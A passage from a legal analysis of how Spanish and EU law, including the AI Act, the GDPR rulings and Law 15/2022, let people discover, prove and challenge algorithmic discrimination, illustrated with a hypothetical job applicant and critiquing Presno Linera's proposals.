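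| Predicting who will offend | Ban | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Inferring emotions | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Ban for all sensitive or protected characteristics | Ban for inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
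| Indiscriminate collection of facial images for databases | Ban | Ban |

The narrower ban on biometric sorting matters for equality because it leaves out age and disability. A program that classifies faces by age comes under the high-risk rules instead.

Presno Linera tolerated some predictive policing because of VioGén, the Interior Ministry's tool for estimating the danger to women who report gender violence. By 30 September 2023 it had assessed 770,944 cases. Of the 81,319 that police were still following, it rated 868 as high risk and 23 as extreme. He did not count VioGén as AI because it used statistical models and did not learn from data, but he thought a total ban was unlikely even if it became AI. He judged it suitable, necessary and proportionate because specialists supervised the measures against the alleged aggressor, which matched the risk and lasted a limited time.

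He then added that a more rigorous assessment would require the Ministry to reveal how much weight the tool gave to each kind of data. Without knowing those weights, it is hard to see how he could be confident that the tool was proportionate. His assessment also leaves out equality, because he weighs the man's rights against the woman's but does not ask whether VioGén underestimates the danger to some groups of women, such as foreigners.

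### From his list to the AI Act

In the chapter for HelpAge International España, Presno Linera lists twelve points from the Parliament's text as duties of health administrations, but many of them bind member states or providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market. Providers must manage risks, control bias and design for human oversight, and member states must promote useful research. A health service that buys its software benefits from these duties but is not itself responsible for most of them.

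The list's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities remains in Article 5 of the final Act. It covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability and social or economic situation, but no longer those due to personality traits. It applies only when a system seriously distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a program that pressures confused patients to buy a treatment, but not to one that miscalculates a dose.

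Article 10 is more useful to older patients. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. This is close to Presno Linera's request that medical AI take account of data from older people. Lousada Arochena counts only one other reference to discrimination in the Act's articles, and concludes that the Act regulates a market and leaves existing anti-discrimination law unchanged.

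The AI Act also kept human oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. The Parliament wanted those people to have enough knowledge, support and authority, and Article 26 makes this the responsibility of the organisation that uses the system, so here the hospital does have a duty of its own. Presno Linera also wanted general education about AI, to make democratic control possible, but Article 4 only requires providers and users of AI to train their staff and others who operate systems for them.

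In the survey by Aba and colleagues, Presno Linera puts impact assessment first among the stronger duties that AI requires, and quotes Article 27. Before using a system, an organisation must describe how, how often and for how long it will use it, whom the system may affect and what specific harm they risk. It must also plan human oversight and say what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

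He presents this as a duty for high-risk systems, but Article 27 does not cover all of them. It applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services, and only for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits or health services, or sorting emergency patients. It does not apply to software that suggests a diagnosis or a dose, which is normally high-risk because it is a medical device. The woman who received too high a dose would therefore not have the protection he puts first.

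The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, Articles 10, 14 and 27 would apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and Articles 10 and 14 would apply to medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules until December 2027 at the latest for Annex III and August 2028 for medical devices.

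On either timetable, providers of dosing software do not yet have to comply with Articles 10 and 14 in December 2026. For benefits and other Annex III uses, Articles 10, 14 and 27 apply by then unless the postponement is in force. EU data protection law already requires hospitals to assess the risks before they process health data on a large scale, and Law 15/2022 forbids them to discriminate.

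## How a person can discover, prove and challenge discrimination

Suppose Elena applies to a logistics company for a job as a warehouse supervisor. A program scores the applications, and she receives a rejection that doesn't mention the program. Spanish law forbids the company from discriminating against her, but so far she has no reason to suspect that it did.

### Finding out

Presno Linera wants people to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them. He asks employers to inform workers before introducing it. For consumers, he quotes the European Parliament's resolution of October 2020, which says they should be told that an algorithmic system exists, the reasoning behind it, how to reach a human with the power to decide, and how to challenge and correct the result. In the chapter for HelpAge International España, he says older patients should be able to ask for a clear explanation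 of the system's role in a decision, its main parameters and the data used. Otherwise, he warns, AI could bring back paternalistic medicine, with a system taking the role doctors used to have.

He took that right from the Parliament's draft of the AI Act, and the final version is narrower. Under Article 86, a person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the "main elements" of the decision, but the text no longer mentions the input data. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The use must also be listed in Annex III. Elena could rely on the article because the list includes recruitment. The older patient who received too much of a drug could not, because software that suggests a dose is not listed, although Presno Linera wanted the right for patients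 like her.

To ask for an explanation, Elena also needs to know that an AI system was involved in the decision. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. When these duties apply depends on the Act's disputed timetable.

Works councils can already enforce their right to information about algorithms in court. On 4 July 2025 the Audiencia Nacional, a court with nationwide jurisdiction, required Foundever Spain to inform workers' representatives about the algorithms that organise shifts and breaks. The works council at the logistics company could therefore learn the rules behind the recruitment program. But Elena doesn't work there, so she depends on the council being willing to act for an outsider.

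### What the credit-scoring rulings add

Data protection law gives her a more direct route. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 15 entitles the person concerned to meaningful information about the logic behind them. One way to avoid these rules was to have one company calculate a score and another make the decision.

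The EU Court of Justice closed that gap on 7 December 2023 in SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender an applicant's score, and the lender then refused the applicant a loan. The agency would not reveal how it weighed the applicant's data, and the lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

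Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula does not meet this duty, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

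Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El coste social de la eficiencia tecnológica*, reads SCHUFA as covering programs that screen CVs or predict reoffending. This reading is less convincing for reoffending than for CVs, because police and prison authorities process such data under a separate directive. For CVs, it is convincing when recruiters nearly always follow the ranking, so Elena has a good claim to an explanation if the recruiter looked only at the candidates the program put on top. She might learn from the explanation that she would have made the shortlist with a forklift licence, but she would not learn how other women fared.

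### The BOSCO source code

If Elena had applied to a public body for a benefit, she could also have used the law on access to public information. BOSCO is a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for public transparency, found that BOSCO was refusing the discount to people who qualified, and fought for years to see its source code. In February 2019 the Transparency Council granted only part of Civio's request. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *ATS 14188/2024* (2024), an order in the same case, an appeal court upheld the refusal to release the code because disclosure would harm intellectual property.

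The dispute ended on 11 September 2025, when Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) weighed the competing interests and ruled in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) that the ministry had to provide the code. The court described access to public information as both an objective principle that guides the administration and a constitutional right that individuals can enforce. This is in tension with Presno Linera's view that AI transforms mainly the objective dimension of rights, because a dispute about a program strengthened an individual right. The judgment doesn't contradict his view as it applies to equality, since it is about access to information.

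BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, so an expert who reads the code can find a wrong rule. The expert would learn much less from the code of a machine-learning program without the training data and the values the program learned from them. It also took Civio more than six years after the Transparency Council's decision to win. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) proposes holding public bodies' algorithms to the same standards of transparency as regulations, because both determine decisions in advance. A ministry would then presumably have to publish the code before using the program, so claimants would not have to spend years asking for it.

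### Who has to prove what

Presno Linera does not explain how someone like Elena could prove her case. His 2022 article has a section on the guarantees of fundamental rights, and he answers a question about new ones in the survey by Aba and colleagues, but he does not mention the burden of proof in either. This is a serious omission, because the rule that shifts this burden is probably the existing rule that helps her most. Citing it would also have supported his case against new fundamental rights. Martínez Cristóbal also sees no need to amend the Constitution, but does want new rules on proof under Article 14.

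Spanish and EU law already provide part of what Presno Linera wants. Under Article 30 of Spain's Law 15/2022, a claimant alleging discrimination must produce well-founded indications of it. The other side must then provide an objective and reasonable justification, with sufficient proof, for its actions and their proportionality. Under a similar rule in EU equality directives, once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. The Spanish rule does not apply in criminal cases or when an authority imposes an administrative penalty.

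The Court of Justice ruled on an opaque pay system in Danfoss (C-109/88) in 1989, long before algorithmic discrimination became a concern. A Danish employer paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not tell how the employer calculated them, and a union showed that women in the group it examined earned on average 6.85 percent less than men. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice does not discriminate. She does not have to identify which criterion caused the difference.

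Meister (C-415/10), decided in 2012, is less helpful. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, for work as a software developer without interviewing her or telling her whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that EU law gives a rejected applicant no right to that information, even if she plausibly meets the requirements. But a national court may count a refusal to disclose anything among the facts that suggest discrimination. It could also consider that the company did not dispute Meister's expertise and had not invited her to an interview.

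### An invented example with 400 applicants

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the logistics company, and the program shortlists 40 women (20 percent) and 80 men (40 percent). If selection were unrelated to sex, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. EU law sets no numerical threshold, but US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. Here the women's rate is half the men's.

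If Elena has these figures, she has shown that an apparently neutral procedure puts women at a particular disadvantage, which should be enough for a court to presume indirect discrimination. She has not shown that the program used sex as a criterion or that she herself deserved a place on the shortlist, but she doesn't need to at this stage.

The company can dispute the figures or justify them. It might prove, for example, that 80 of the women and 160 of the men hold a forklift licence, and that the program shortlisted half of the licence holders of each sex and nobody else. The licence would then account for the whole gap, but the company would still have to prove that supervisors need one and that a less harmful requirement, such as a short course after hiring, would not work equally well. The defence would fail if supervisors spent the day at a desk, because they would not need the licence.

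The company must show that what the program measures matters for the job. Saying that the program is accurate is not enough. If the supplier refuses to reveal the criteria, the company will struggle to prove their relevance and will probably lose the case. The company, rather than the applicant, therefore bears the risk of choosing a program that nobody at the company can inspect.

All this assumes that Elena can get the figures. If they are secret, she knows that she was rejected but cannot compare her result with anyone else's. Danfoss does not solve this problem, because the union in that case already had the averages and only the reasons for them were unclear. Under Meister, she could ask for the figures and use the company's silence as one indication of discrimination, but she would need others. Her rights to an explanation do not help much either, because they cover her own application,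 and indirect discrimination shows up in what happens to a group.

The proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system once a claimant had made a plausible case for damages. If the company refused, the court could have presumed a breach of duty. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. A new Product Liability Directive has similar rules on disclosure and covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It could help a patient injured by a wrong dose, but it will not help Elena because it does not compensate people for discrimination alone.

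### Supervisors and other public bodies

A public authority may be able to obtain what Elena cannot. Presno Linera starts with the Ombudsman, who oversees public administrations, uses fundamental rights as the main standard and is Spain's national human rights institution. He notes that the European Ombudsman and the network of European ombudsmen see many questions about AI as central to their work, including transparency and responsibility for decisions. The Ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations but cannot annul a decision. This route would suit someone rejected through BOSCO better than it would suit Elena, whose complaint is against a company.

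His second body, the Spanish Data Protection Agency, also oversees companies. It can order the logistics company to answer a request for information under the GDPR, and it can fine the company. But the agency's job is to enforce data protection law, and a company could process Elena's data openly and still discriminate against her.

In the survey by Aba and colleagues, Presno Linera finds specialised AI bodies reasonable because AI affects many rights besides data protection. Spain created its AI supervision agency, AESIA, by Royal Decree 729/2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The decree expressly requires the agency to reduce risks to equal treatment and non-discrimination, particularly between women and men. Cotino Hueso objects in the same survey that AESIA's rules do not give it the independence it needs for work so close to fundamental rights, an objection that is especially strong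 when the program suspected of discrimination belongs to a ministry.

In 2026 Martínez Cristóbal described AESIA as a body that can impose penalties and also issues detailed technical guides. A government bill drafted in March 2025 would divide supervision between AESIA and other bodies, including the Data Protection Agency. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to the competent supervisor about a breach of the Act. If AESIA fined the company after such a complaint, the fine would not give Elena the job or compensation.

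Presno Linera leaves out the Independent Authority for Equal Treatment and Non-Discrimination, the body most relevant to her problem. The omission is understandable in the 2022 article, which he wrote before Law 15/2022 created the authority, but less so in the 2025 survey. The law lets the authority help victims, investigate on its own initiative and go to court. The government did not approve the authority's internal rules until October 2024. Two EU directives, which member states had to transpose by 19 June 2026, require equality bodies to have sufficient resources and powers.

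Article 77 of the AI Act could enable such a body to help Elena. It allows authorities that protect fundamental rights to demand the documentation that the Act requires for Annex III systems. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, the authorities can ask the market supervisor to organise a test of the system. A test on 400 applications could produce the figures that Elena has no right to see.

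### In court

Asked in Question 5 of the survey whether AI calls for new guarantees of fundamental rights, Presno Linera answers that the courts seem to have sufficient tools, though judges may need "digital literacy" to use them properly. The additions he supports are outside the courts: specialised supervisors and impact assessments before organisations use high-risk systems. He is right about digital literacy, because a judge who cannot see why the licence figures change the meaning of 20 and 40 percent cannot decide Elena's case. But he does not discuss how the judge would get those figures.

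Among the other participants, Hernández Ramos suggests considering a right to "algorithmic due process" that would also bind private parties, and Cotino Hueso wants the law to protect collective interests, for example through effective collective actions. Collective actions are better suited than individual claims to proving discrimination, because an organisation can gather the experiences of many applicants who each know only their own result. Law 15/2022 already allows unions and associations to defend the right to equal treatment in court, subject to certain conditions. In Bologna, unions brought the case against Deliveroo's algorithm.

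Presno Linera insists that courts must be able to review what the administration does with AI. His example is the Tax Agency's plan for 2020–2023, which listed natural language processing, advanced data processing and AI as key technologies. The agency expected automation to free staff for more valuable work and help it fight fraud. He applies the same principle to the independent authorities that supervise AI, so a person should be able to take them to court if they reject that person's complaint.

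For this review to be effective, the taxpayer needs reasons and somebody to hold responsible. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 requires an administration to name in advance the body that supervises an automated system and, where appropriate, audits its source code. It must also name the body responsible for the system in an appeal. Quintana, the reporting judge in the BOSCO case, treats giving reasons as a substantial requirement for automated administrative decisions. A taxpayer who receives only a figure cannot tell whether the agency applied the tax code or a biased pattern from old inspections.

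Presno Linera explains that a person can defend the rights in Articles 14 to 30 of the Constitution through the ordinary procedure, a special fast one, or both at once. The fast procedure deals with the violation of the fundamental right, and the ordinary one with any other illegality. For Articles 31 to 38, only the ordinary procedure is available. Equality is in Article 14, so victims of discrimination can use either procedure or both. The protection of health is in Article 43, outside both groups, which gives an older patient a good reason to frame her complaint as discrimination.

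The fast procedure has a short deadline, which he does not mention. Against a public administration, a claimant normally has ten days to start it, compared with two months for the ordinary procedure. Somebody who learns in the third week that a program made the decision has already missed the deadline. Elena would go to the labour courts, which have their own fast procedure for fundamental rights. If she proved discrimination, Article 27 of Law 15/2022 would presume that she had suffered moral harm, and the court would only have to put a value on it.

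If the courts fail to protect Elena, the last domestic remedy Presno Linera lists is amparo before the Constitutional Court. His single sentence on it makes it sound more accessible than it is. Elena would first have to exhaust the ordinary remedies and then show that her case has special constitutional importance. A first case on algorithmic discrimination might well qualify, because the Court held in STC 155/2009 that a case can have this importance if it raises a question on which the Court has no case law. Amparo is available only against public authorities, so she would also have to argue that the labour courts violated her right to equality by failing to protect it against the company.
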